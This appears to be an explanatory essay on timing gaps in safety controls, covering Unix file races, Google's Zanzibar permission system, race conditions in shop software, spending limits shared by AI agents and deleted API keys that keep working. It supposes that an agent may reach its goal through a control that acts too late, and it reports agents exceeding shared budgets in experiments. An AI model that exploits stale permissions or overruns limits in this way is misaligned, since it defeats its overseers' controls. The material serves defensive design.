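# Timing gaps in safety controls for AI agents

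## How a safety check goes out of date

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, buying things and running code. The people who deploy agents add safety controls. For example, a permission system decides which files an agent may open, an approval step holds a payment until a person agrees to it, and a monitor reads the agent's activity and raises alerts. All of these controls rely on information that can go out of date. Even a bug-free permission system can allow an action that its owner forbade a minute earlier, because the machine that makes the decision has an old version of the rules.

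A control's window is the time during which it acts on information that is no longer true. Such windows existed long before AI agents. The best-studied case is the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if the check still held. The standard example comes from the Unix operating system.

### The Unix file race

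Some Unix programs run with full administrator privileges while working for ordinary users. A mail program, for instance, has to write to many people's mailboxes. When a user tells such a program to save something to a file, the program should refuse unless the user has permission to write to that file. The program therefore first checks with the operating system that the user may write to the file with that name, then opens the file with that name. This check is the only safeguard, because the program's own privileges let it open any file. If the name comes to refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked, possibly the one that holds the system's passwords.

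In 1996 Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, took apart this flaw, which two studies of operating-system security had already described in the 1970s. The trouble lies in how Unix looks names up. A name such as /home/ann/notes is a set of directions: start at the top, find "home", inside it find "ann", inside that find "notes". The system follows the directions afresh each time a program uses the name, and anyone who can alter one of the stops can change the destination. Bishop and Dilger proved a rule that amounts to this. Number the parts of the path from 1 to n, with the file itself as the last, and let c stand at 1 for any part whose meaning some untrusted user can change between check and use, and at 0 for every other part. The name as a whole is trustworthy only if

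c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = 0

One loose directory anywhere along the path makes the check worthless.

An interval between a check and the action that depends on it is exploitable only if somebody untrusted can change what the checked name refers to during that interval. The same program can therefore be safe on one computer and unsafe on another. Bishop and Dilger ran a prototype analyser over sendmail, a mail program that intruders had exploited before, and it flagged 24 suspicious intervals. Reading the code by hand showed that only five were real, one of which let a user loosen the protection on other people's confidential files. The two researchers also showed that no tool can determine for every possible program whether it contains such a flaw.

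Two remedies have lasted. A program can open the file once and do all further checking and writing through the file descriptor it receives, a handle that stays attached to the file whatever later happens to the name. The sendmail repair worked this way. Alternatively, the operating system can combine the check and the use in one operation, leaving no gap between them. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents that act on web pages after the pages have changed, draws from both remedies the principle that systems should avoid checking a changeable reference and then reusing it, and should keep any remaining check close to the operation that needs it.

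Early binding can close one timing gap but open another, which may last far longer. The handle fixes which file the program uses, but Unix checks permission only when the program opens the file, not at each read or write. The program can therefore keep reading after the owner withdraws access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the dilemma this creates. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off immediately may badly disrupt legitimate work.

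### Four kinds of window

Inside a single computer these intervals usually last a small fraction of a second. They stretch to seconds, minutes or more when one machine records a decision and another enforces it. The link between the two is often a credential, something a person or program presents to prove its identity or rights, such as a password or a key. An access token is a credential that a server issues after a login and that the holder then shows with every request. An earlier form is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as "incontestable proof" of authority. Accepting such a ticket without checking with the issuer is convenient, but it also means a server can grant access that the issuer has since decided to withdraw.

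Propagation delay is the time a change takes to reach every machine that must enforce it. When a bank blocks a stolen card, its own computers reject the card immediately, but a payment terminal on an aeroplane keeps accepting it until the terminal next connects. A stale copy is a locally stored, or cached, version of a permission or fact that has since changed at its source. For example, a doorman's printed guest list becomes stale when the host crosses a name off the original.

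Revocation lag is the time between withdrawing a permission and the last moment at which it still works. If a hotel cancels a booking at noon but the guest's key card opens the room until an hour programmed into the card, the lag runs from noon until that hour. Propagation delay and stale copies often contribute to the lag, but the total is more useful to anyone overseeing an agent because it covers the whole period until access ends. Saltzer and Schroeder already mention expiry dates and usage counts on passwords as a way to limit how long a compromised password stays useful.

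After-the-fact audit leaves a different kind of gap, because it reviews actions that have already happened. An accountant who checks expense claims at the end of the month may have accurate records, but the company has already paid. Saltzer and Schroeder call this idea compromise recording and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They considered it rare in computer systems because a clever intruder can undo both the logical damage and the record of it. The alternative is a blocking check, which must finish before the action can happen.

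The value of an audit depends on what people can still undo when they read it. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted the actions of a computer system by whether they can be undone. A database can reverse a change to a record, but what Gray called real actions, such as those of cash dispensers and aeroplane wings, cannot be reversed. In an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile. A transaction, in Gray's sense, is a group of actions that take effect together or not at all. Once it commits, people can correct it only with a further, compensating transaction, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the rest.

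Staleness should be measured at the commit point, the moment after which the actor can no longer take an action back. A permission that was current when an agent drew up its plan may be ten minutes old by the commit point, when the agent sends the email.

### What an up-to-date answer costs

The obvious solution is to check everything, every time, at the source. Saltzer and Schroeder made part of this a design principle called complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to pass a check of authority, with no way around it. They also wrote that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and must update any results they do remember whenever authority changes. Most large systems today remember results anyway, for decent reasons.

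A service with users on several continents keeps copies of its data on many machines so that it can survive the failure of one and users don't have to wait on a distant server. Strong consistency means that every check uses the latest data. Eventual consistency guarantees only that all copies will agree in the end, with no time limit. Bounded staleness lies between them and allows copies to be out of date by no more than a stated amount, such as five minutes. *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball* (Terry, 2013) compares these and other guarantees by working out which scores a reader could see in the middle of a game that the home team is winning 5 to 2.

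| Guarantee | Scores a reader may get (visitors–home) | Speed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2–5 | poor | poor |
| Bounded (one inning) | 2–3, 2–4, 2–5 | okay | poor |
| Eventual | any of 18 | excellent | excellent |

The 18 possible scores include 2–0, which never occurred because the home team never trailed. A reader gets this score by taking the visitors' runs from a fresh copy and the home team's from an old one. A permission check that combines two records, such as who belongs to a team and what the team may open, can likewise produce a combination that never existed. The ratings are Terry's rough judgments. Bounded staleness has poor availability because a copy that has lost contact with the others cannot confirm that it is recent enough, so it has to refuse the read.

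Strong consistency, which guarantees that every reader gets the latest value, can prevent changes when a machine fails. All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an account of the thinking behind Amazon's storage systems, describes keeping N copies of a record, requiring W of them to acknowledge a change before it counts as complete, and having each reader consult R. If W + R > N, every reader consults at least one machine that acknowledged the latest change, and so finds the latest value. Three copies with W = 2 and R = 2 meet this condition. But if W = 3 and one of the three machines is down, no change can be completed, including one that withdraws a permission.

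Under the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer presented in 2000, a system split in two by a network failure can either give consistent answers or always respond, but not both. Such splits are uncommon, and Abadi (2012) argues in *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design* that the trade-off between consistency and waiting time during normal operation has shaped real databases more directly. According to Terry, reading from a remote server can take up to 100 times as long as reading from a local one, and a service that checks permissions against a remote server on every request adds that delay each time.

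A lease is a permission that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it. It limits, with little overhead, how long the holder can go without checking again. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for machines that keep local copies of files held on a central server. A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which it can use its copy without asking the server. The lease has to cover the file's name and permissions as well as its contents. Anyone who wants to change the file must wait until every leaseholder agrees or the lease runs out, so a crashed or unreachable machine can delay a change by at most one term.

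If a workstation reads a file R times a second, one lease renewal covers 1 + Rt reads over a term of t seconds. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864 on their own system, so a ten-second term covers about 9.6 reads per renewal and cuts checking traffic to roughly a tenth. Total server traffic fell by 27 percent, to within 4.5 percent of the level under a lease that never expired. The measurements come from one workstation recompiling one program in the 1980s, so the exact figures will not carry over to other systems. Most of the saving probably still comes in the first few seconds, and allowing copies to stay valid for hours often saves little more.

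Access tokens with an expiry time use half of this design. They expire on their own, but the issuer usually changes the rules without waiting for the holder to agree. The holder may therefore keep using a revoked permission until the token expires, so the revocation lag is at most the token's lifetime.

### Accidents, attackers and agents

Bishop and Dilger's two conditions, an interval and someone able to change things during it, also help to classify the ways a window does damage. Sometimes the change comes from ordinary activity, without anyone intending it. On 19 October 2025 the cloud company AWS lost the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services depend, in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three independent copies of a program keep the address records current by applying successive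 plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One copy ran into unusual delays and kept retrying. Meanwhile, another applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy then wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that "was stale by this time", and the clean-up deleted that plan as obsolete, which left the address records empty.

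Engineers restored the records at 2:25 the next morning, and customers regained access over the following 15 minutes as their cached copies expired. Leases then prolonged the disruption. The physical servers that host customers' virtual machines hold leases with a managing program, which must check each server every few minutes, and those checks relied on DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but a server whose lease had lapsed could not start new ones. So many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out, and engineers had to throttle the work and restart the managing program's hosts. When a lease can't be renewed, the system refuses new work. That is usually the right default for a safety control, but the refusals can continue for hours after the original fault is fixed.

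An accident requires two rare events to coincide, but an outside attacker can make them coincide on purpose. In the Unix file race, the attacker arranges the change, picks the moment and can try again after a miss. The average length of the window between check and use is therefore a poor measure of the danger, since any window the attacker can hit is enough.

An adaptive agent changes what it does in response to the controls it meets, and it also chooses when to act. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. An agent fits that description well. It holds valid credentials and sees which of its requests succeed. Even an agent that isn't hostile may settle on whatever route finishes its task, including one that works only because a control acts too late.

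Designers also made assumptions about people that may not hold for software agents. In the ten seconds after access ends, a person may manage a click or two, while a program can send hundreds of requests, and each copy running in parallel adds more. Gray and Cheriton observed in 1989 that faster processors fit more operations into a single lease. Parallel copies can all pass a check that only one should pass if they read the same record before any of them changes it. Automatic retries make such unlikely coincidences likely. They can also do harm without a lapse in control. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent that naively retries after a one-time code expires can lock itself out repeatedly.

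*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) locates the new TOCTOU gap between an agent's successive tool calls, the steps in which it reads from or acts on outside systems. The gap arises because the language model has to interpret one result before it makes the next call. That can take seconds, much longer than the gap in the Unix file race. The information the agent acts on can go out of date in that time, even though the agent may still be too fast for the people overseeing it.

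## Google's Zanzibar: when an old copy of the permissions is good enough

Zanzibar is the system that decides who may see or change what across Google's services, including Drive, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and Google Cloud. Google first built it for its social network Google+, where users wanted to share a post with one group without accidentally exposing it to another, according to Oso's *From Google to Airbnb*, a report of a Q&A with Abhishek Parmar, one of Zanzibar's creators. Until then, each product team handled permissions separately and often inconsistently. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system after more than five years of use. Much of its design depends on how old the permissions used for a decision may be, which depends on whether the document has changed since those permissions were current.

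Zanzibar stores permissions as short statements that link a user or group to an object, such as "members of the engineering group may view this document". It held more than two trillion of them by Pang and colleagues' count, with full copies in more than 30 places around the world. Over a sample week in December 2018, permission checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second and changes to permissions at about 25,000 a second. A check may have to follow a long chain of groups inside groups, and a single Drive search may need hundreds of checks before Google can show any results. If Zanzibar doesn't respond, the service that sent the check must refuse access.

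Google answers most permission checks from a nearby copy of the permissions, which may be a few seconds old. This avoids the delays and refusals that come with strong consistency.

### The new enemy problem

Pang and colleagues give two examples of the failure they wanted to prevent, which they call the "new enemy" problem. Someone loses access but then sees material added after the removal, because a check relied on outdated permissions.

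In the first example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may open a folder. Alice then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, which changes their permissions to match the folder's. A server that has received the move but not Bob's removal will let Bob open the new documents.

In the second, Alice removes Bob from a single document and then asks Charlie to add new text to it. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read text that Alice meant to keep from him.

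In both examples, Bob encounters the gap by accident when he opens a file at the wrong moment. Pang and colleagues present these gaps as hazards to design against and report no incident in which anyone used one deliberately.

Faster propagation alone does not solve the problem. Suppose every change reached every server within a second, but in no fixed order. During that second, Bob might still be able to open the documents Charlie moved. A slower system would protect Alice better in this case if changes always arrived in the order people made them. Even if they took a full minute, each server would process Bob's removal before the move, so it would never apply the folder's old permissions to the new documents.

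Keeping the order is hard because Alice may have asked Charlie over the phone, leaving no computer record that one change led to the other. Google solves this by ordering changes by time. Zanzibar keeps its permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives every change a timestamp precise to the microsecond. Spanner guarantees that if one change led to another, the earlier one has the lower timestamp, a property called external consistency. Zanzibar evaluates each check against a snapshot, which is the permissions as they stood at one timestamp. Any snapshot that contains Charlie's move also contains Bob's removal. Snapshots also rule out the impossible scores in Terry's baseball example.

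### How a zookie works

Snapshots alone do not fix the second example, because the text of a document sits outside Zanzibar, in the storage of whichever service holds it. A perfectly consistent snapshot from before Bob's removal would still let Bob read the new text. The service therefore stores a token with the text, called a zookie (from "Zanzibar" and "cookie"), which carries a timestamp. The process has four steps:

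1. When Charlie saves the new text, the service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar checks this against the latest permissions.
2. If Charlie may, Zanzibar returns a zookie with the timestamp of the snapshot it used. Bob's removal came earlier, so it has a lower timestamp.
3. The service saves the text and the zookie together in one operation.
4. When someone later opens the document, the service sends the zookie along with the permission check. Zanzibar may use any snapshot at least as fresh as the zookie.

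If T_c is the timestamp stored with the content and T is the timestamp of the snapshot used for a check, the rule is

T ≥ T_c

Suppose Alice removes Bob's access at 12:00:00 and Charlie saves the new text at 12:00:05. Bob tries to open the document at 12:00:08, when the nearest copy of the permissions is complete only up to 11:59:58. Without the zookie, Zanzibar could use that copy and let Bob in. With the zookie, Zanzibar must use permissions from 12:00:05 or later, so it fetches fresher data from farther away and finds the removal. An hour later, almost any nearby copy will be recent enough for the same zookie, so the check will be quick again.

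### Safe and Recent requests

Zanzibar can use any snapshot at least as fresh as the zookie requires. It rounds its timestamps up to a coarse unit, such as one or ten seconds, so that many checks use the same snapshot and can share results, which saves a great deal of work. When a request carries no zookie, the server picks the freshest snapshot that it can usually read without contacting another location. It tracks how often reads of different ages require contacting another location and adjusts its choice accordingly.

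Pang and colleagues call a request Safe if its zookie is more than ten seconds old, because nearby machines can usually answer it. Requests with newer zookies are called Recent and often need a trip to another region. The ten-second cutoff is slightly longer than the eight-second interval at which the storage system signals its copies. Safe checks outnumber Recent ones by about a hundred to one, since most documents people open have not changed in the last ten seconds.

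Pang and colleagues published these response times, averaged over a week:

| Request | Half finish within | 95% finish within | 99% finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe check | 3.0 ms | 9.5 ms | 15.0 ms |
| Recent check | 2.9 ms | 60.0 ms | 76.3 ms |
| Change to permissions | 127 ms | 233 ms | 401 ms |

The typical Recent check is as fast as the typical Safe one, but the slowest few percent of Recent checks take longer than the slowest few percent of Safe ones. A search has to wait for many checks, so a few slow ones can delay it. If a search needed 100 Recent checks and their delays were independent, the chance that at least one took 60 milliseconds or longer would be over 99 percent.

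Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999 percent for three years, with less than two minutes of global downtime a quarter. Google measured this by replaying a sample of real requests, and counted a Safe request as answered if the reply came within 5 seconds and a Recent request if it came within 15. The limit for Recent requests is longer because Spanner may need ten seconds to choose a new lead machine after a failure.

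### What the guarantee leaves out

If Charlie never adds new text, the document keeps the zookie from its last edit, perhaps a week ago. A copy of the permissions from just before Bob's removal is fresh enough to satisfy that zookie, so Bob can still open the document for a short time. The zookie does not limit how long this lasts. If nobody has edited a document for a year, its zookie is a year old, and the rule T ≥ T_c would accept permissions almost as old. The lag stays short in practice because Zanzibar chooses recent snapshots by default, but Pang and colleagues describe that default as purely a performance optimisation and do not say how long the lag is. For SpiceDB, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, the default limit is about five seconds, according to *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) by AuthZed, the company that makes SpiceDB.

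AuthZed argues that this lag is harmless because the user could see the same contents a few seconds earlier. Moshenko (2021), in *Enforcing Causal Ordering in Distributed Systems*, an article for the same company, adds that the user might have saved a copy anyway. This is convincing for a document Bob has already read, but less so for the thousands of files that an employee is allowed to open but never has. The difference between being allowed to read a file and having read it matters more when the reader is a program that can copy many files in five seconds.

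AuthZed's SpiceDB documentation, *Consistency*, recommends storing a new token whenever someone's access to a document changes, which can close the gap for that document. This is harder when someone is removed from a large group, because the service would have to find every document the group can open and store a new token for each. Zanzibar also lets the service that removed the person require that its next checks reflect the removal, but other services get no notice of the change and so nothing prompts them to request fresher data.

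The lag affects new permissions too. If Alice gives Dana access to an old document, the system may still refuse her for a few seconds. Moshenko describes accepting some wrong refusals as a deliberate trade for speed.

### Since 2019

Later public information comes mainly from Google's product documentation and the makers of similar systems. Pang and colleagues wrote that Google Cloud's permission system is a layer on top of Zanzibar. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated in August 2026, says a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to take effect but may take seven minutes or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and could take hours, and removing someone is generally slower than adding them. For safety, removals should be the faster of the two, because a late removal leaves access open while a late addition only causes inconvenience.

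Google does not explain the difference on that page. One plausible cause is that services built on top of a permission system keep their own copies, and the delays add up. For example, the commercial permission service Auth0 FGA has two layers of cache that each keep results for ten seconds, so a deleted permission may still appear in answers for up to 20 seconds (Auth0 FGA documentation, *Query Consistency Modes*).

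Zanzibar's successors also differ in how much of its protection they keep. SpiceDB has an equivalent of the zookie and lets an application choose among four levels of freshness for each request. AuthZed warns that using only the fastest level leaves a period in which the new enemy problem can occur. OpenFGA, another open-source system, uses Zanzibar's permission model but not its globally distributed database, according to OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*. It has no zookies, although its developers are considering a similar feature. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* explains that an application can ask for a cached answer or a fresh one, and that caching is off by default.

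AI products now use these systems too. OpenAI uses AuthZed's service to control which company documents ChatGPT may draw on when it answers an employee. AuthZed says in a customer story that there are more than 37 billion of these documents. OpenAI copies their permissions from outside services such as Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. This adds another possible delay, because even the freshest check of OpenAI's copy will miss a removal made in Drive until that removal reaches the copy.

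### From reading documents to taking actions

The argument for tolerating old permissions depends on the user learning nothing new, so it doesn't justify allowing an action. AuthZed gives deletion as a counterexample. If someone lost the right to delete a document a few seconds ago and tries to delete it now, the attempt should fail. Zanzibar likewise uses the latest permissions for every check on an edit.

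That rule would cover much of what an agent does in a shared document. But Zanzibar does not require the service to check the permission and save the edit in a single transaction, so an editor who loses access between the two steps may still save. SpiceDB's strictest setting has a similar limit, because it uses the permissions as they stood when the check began. These gaps are brief if the service checks immediately before saving.

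Many actions also leave no document where a service could store a zookie. For an email or a payment, the service has to check the latest permissions just before the commit point, even if nothing else has changed.

This would usually be practical. Google needs old copies because it handles millions of checks a second while people wait for pages to load. An agent's reasoning between actions can already take seconds, while 99 percent of Zanzibar's Recent checks finish in under a tenth of a second. Checks against the latest permissions may be somewhat slower, and Pang and colleagues do not report their speed separately. During a failure the agent might have to wait 15 seconds or stop, which seems acceptable for a payment or a deletion.

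Fresher permissions would still leave some problems unsolved. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that Zanzibar and its successors assume human users and static resources, and do not natively handle permissions that change partway through an agent's task. If an agent has summarised a document before its access ends, a fresh check will stop it opening the document again but will not remove the summary from its working material. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that permissions based on relationships, such as owner or editor, cannot express whether a series of steps stays within an approved purpose. An agent could therefore be permitted to take every step in a series that nobody would have approved as a whole.

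*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a system like Zanzibar as the base layer, which records what each user or agent may do in general, and adding further checks while the agent works. This division makes sense because Zanzibar was not designed to evaluate plans. It also doesn't keep a running total, so a limit shared by several agents, such as a budget, needs a separate control.

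## Online shops: spending limits broken by simultaneous requests

Reading a document does not use up the permission to read it, but spending money does use up a budget. Suppose a company lets its staff spend 100 in total from one account, and two servers approve the purchases. One employee asks the first server to approve a purchase of 60. At the same moment another employee asks the second server to approve a different purchase of 60. Each server looks up the total, finds nothing spent, and calculates

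0 + 60 ≤ 100

Both servers approve, and the company has spent 120. Either approval alone would have been correct. If the second request had come a little later, the server would have found 60 already spent and refused, because another 60 would exceed the limit of 100.

Both servers could read an up-to-date total from one strongly consistent record and still exceed the limit together, if both read it before either adds its purchase. The total of zero they read is out of date by the time the second purchase goes through. This is a TOCTOU flaw in which each request invalidates the other's check. The possible overspending grows with the number of servers. If ten read zero at once, they could approve 1,000 between them.

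### Flaws in popular shop software

In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) investigated how common such flaws are in software that handles money, and whether an outsider could exploit them using only a website's public functions. They examined 12 popular e-commerce applications, including WooCommerce, Magento and OpenCart, which merchants install on their own servers to run a shop. About two million websites used these applications, more than half of all online shops at the time.

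Warszawski and Bailis focused on three rules. The stock count must match the orders and never fall below zero, a gift voucher must not pay for more than its limit, and the customer's payment must cover everything in the order. They recorded what each program did in its database during ordinary shopping, then used a tool to identify which steps could interfere when requests overlapped. For a typical program, the tool flagged 37 combinations that touched the relevant data. As with Bishop and Dilger's analyser, people had to check which of these were real problems, and Warszawski and Bailis did so on their own test installations.

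The researchers confirmed 22 flaws in 11 of the 12 programs. Nine flaws corrupted the stock count. Eight let a customer overspend a voucher, a feature only nine of the programs offered. In Magento, OpenCart and Oscar, a customer could spend one gift card any number of times. The remaining five were probably the most serious, because they let a customer receive goods without paying.

Database settings caused five of the 22 cases. Gray's transactions take effect as a whole or not at all, but two transactions that run at once can still interfere. Serializable isolation prevents this by guaranteeing the same result as running the transactions one after another. Many databases use a weaker setting by default. In the other 17 cases, the program did not put the check and the update in the same transaction, so even the strictest setting would not have helped. Magento locked the stock record while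 reducing the count, but relied on a quantity it had read before taking the lock.

One common fix is to lock the record when checking it and hold the lock until the purchase is complete. A second request then waits and reads the updated total. Spree, the one program with no flaws, protected its stock this way. It also checked each voucher three times, twice after marking it as used, so colliding requests caused a failed checkout rather than an overspent voucher.

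Warszawski and Bailis did not test live shops, and some merchants may have repaired their own copies. For eight of the flaws, they had to slow the link between the program and its database to produce a collision. But such flaws had already caused damage in live systems. One Magento user, whose site ran 18 copies of its front end, reported that a sale had left a product with a stock of −14. That was apparently an accident, but in March 2014 an outside attacker used a flaw of the same kind to steal all the Bitcoin stored at the exchange Flexcoin, which then shut down.

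Developers reacted in very different ways. Warszawski and Bailis reported 18 of the flaws, and developers had confirmed seven by the time the study appeared. Oscar's developers proposed adding a lock. OpenCart's developer closed both reports and blocked the researchers from replying. Broadleaf's developers considered simultaneous use of a voucher a feature, because a failed checkout annoys customers. That choice is reasonable only if nobody sends simultaneous requests on purpose. Eight years later, *RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, still described these flaws as a significant security threat.

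### Which rules need coordination

Locks make servers wait for one another, and the wait is much longer across a continent than inside one building. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) calculated from measured network delays that servers in Virginia and Oregon could make only about 12 coordinated changes a second to the same record, and servers in eight regions around the world only about two. Bailis and colleagues therefore looked for a way to tell when servers can safely make changes without coordinating.

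Their test starts with two servers that hold the same valid records. Each server makes its own changes and obeys the rule on its own copy, and then the two merge their records. The rule survives independent decisions if the merged records always obey it too. Write I(D) for "the records D obey the rule" and D₁ ⊔ D₂ for the merged records. The condition is that, for all records the two servers could reach in this way,

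if I(D₁) and I(D₂), then I(D₁ ⊔ D₂)

In the spending example, D₁ and D₂ each contain one purchase of 60 and obey the limit, but the merged records total 120 and break it. Bailis and colleagues proved that servers can keep the rule without consulting each other if the condition holds, and that no design can guarantee the rule while every server keeps answering on its own if the condition fails.

The result depends on the change as well as the rule, as these examples from a payroll system show:

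| Rule | Change | Can servers decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Every employee has a last name | Any | Yes |
| Salaries stay above a minimum | Raise a salary | Yes |
| Salaries stay above a minimum | Cut a salary | No |
| ID numbers are unique | Server picks a number from its own range | Yes |
| ID numbers are unique | Someone asks for a particular number | No |
| At least one user remains | Remove a user | No |

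Many ordinary rules pass the test. Bailis and colleagues applied it to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 of its 12 rules needed no coordination. Spending limits fail for the same reason as salary cuts. Any requirement that a check reflect the latest change also fails, so withdrawing a permission with immediate effect always requires coordination.

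### Reserving a share of the limit

Servers can do much of this coordination in advance. Suppose the company gives each of its two servers a reserved share of 50. If s₁ and s₂ are the amounts the servers have approved, each server needs to check only its own:

s₁ ≤ 50 and s₂ ≤ 50, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 100

The servers can now lose contact for a day without breaking the limit, but a server may reject a valid purchase. If an employee asks for 60 when nobody has spent anything, neither server can approve it alone, although the company's limit allows it. The first server can request a transfer of 10 from the second server's share, but only if the two are in contact. Smaller shares make such rejections more common, and with five servers each would hold only 20.

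Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, built this idea into a database whose copies may be out of date. The limit still holds because only the server that owns a share can spend it or give it away, so that server's record always includes everything that has left its share. The record may lack a recent transfer from another server, but then it shows less than the server can actually spend. An old copy can therefore only cause an unnecessary refusal, unlike in Zanzibar, where it can let in someone who should be kept out.

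### Two purchasing agents with one permission

AI agents exceed budgets too. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued 63 incidents and warned that a single loop of retries can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Delegation can also cause overspending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of recent research, gives the example of a user who authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and gives each permission to buy one item. Both stay within their permission, but the user ends up with two items.

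Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping one record of the limit for the whole task and making each agent reserve part of it before buying. Checking what remains and reserving it must be one indivisible step. Once the first agent has reserved the only item allowed, the second cannot buy anything. Agents using a common pool must contact the shared record before every purchase, which fixed shares don't require, but no agent is blocked because another holds an unused share. The extra wait is usually acceptable, as it is with fresh permission checks.

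*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) contains a short proof that this works. For a task budget B, the system accepts a new reservation only if

reserved + spent ≤ B

still holds afterwards. A completed purchase just moves an amount from "reserved" to "spent". The total therefore never exceeds B, regardless of how many agents share the task or how often they retry. The guarantee covers only one task. A user who runs five tasks with budgets of 100 each could still spend 500, unless the tasks also draw on a shared overall budget.

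Showing agents the running total is a weaker control than having software enforce the limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a joint allowance of 20 commands. The teams exceeded it in all five runs without a live count, and in four out of five when they could see one. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20. Five runs are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large. The agents were not trying to evade the limit; each had good reasons for its own commands, and none was responsible for the total.

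Stopping agents after losses appear also works less well than reserving in advance. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents whose company was willing to put 250,000 dollars at risk. Each agent could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and a price alert made them all want to buy at once. With individual caps alone, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With reservations, they never exceeded it. When a circuit breaker halted purchases once recorded losses reached the limit, the agents still reached 1.03 times the limit with instant data and 2.2 times with delayed data. Reservation let through only 14 percent of purchases during the rush, and it depends on estimating correctly how much each purchase puts at risk.

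### Unknown outcomes and irreversible actions

Reserving money becomes awkward when an agent sends a payment and gets no reply. Releasing the reserved money could allow a second purchase, as Zhou and Zhang point out, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a release leads to overspending. Two agents have a budget of two payments, one each. The second agent makes its payment. The first agent sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the system assumes the payment failed and gives the first agent's allowance to the second agent, which spends it. The first agent's payment then goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

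Waiting longer before releasing the money does not remove the risk, because the reply could arrive even later. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, or write it off if no confirmation comes. *TrustBound* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents, also keeps money reserved when an agent may already have spent it. If an agent has claimed 300 dollars of a 500-dollar travel budget and someone then withdraws the allowance, the 300 dollars stay reserved.

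An agent that retries a payment, or repeats it when a paused task resumes, risks buying the same thing twice. A payment service can detect the repeat if both requests carry the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the order or use a different tool, and the repeat would then look like a new purchase to the payment service.

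Withdrawing an agent's permission blocks the retry but does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Only the service carrying out the request can stop it, and some services offer no way to cancel. A refund may make up for an accidental second purchase, although Zhu and Wang point out that refunds can fail or cost money, and the agents have still exceeded their limit. Neither a refund nor withdrawn permission can take back confidential information that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

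## Cloud keys that keep working after they are deleted

The owner of a leaked credential usually revokes it before investigating the damage, but on a large cloud platform a revoked credential may keep working for a while. In May 2026 the security vendor Aikido published tests of Google's API keys, which are strings of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. Anyone who has the string can use the key. Leon reports in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* that deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes.

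### What Aikido measured

Aikido ran ten trials over two days. In each one, the testers created a key, deleted it, and kept sending a few requests a second until several minutes had passed without one succeeding. The revocation lag was nearly 8 minutes in the shortest trial and nearly 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16. The testers repeated some checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network fault.

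The deletion took effect on some of Google's servers within seconds and on others only after many minutes. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 percent in another. An owner who tries a deleted key once and sees it refused can't be sure it has stopped working, because the next request may reach a server that still accepts it.

Ten trials also can't establish an upper limit. If the next deletion behaves like the first ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that it will take longer than all of them. Leon acknowledges that the figures may not include the worst case and recommends allowing 30 minutes.

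In a second experiment, Aikido sent requests from machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. During the first minute of one trial, 82 percent of requests from the United States succeeded, compared with 60 percent from Europe and 32 percent from Asia. Over the whole period, the median success rate was 22 percent from Asia and about 49 percent from each of the other two regions. Leon had expected deletions to take effect later in distant regions, and could not explain the result from outside Google. A request sent from Singapore does not necessarily go to a server in Singapore.

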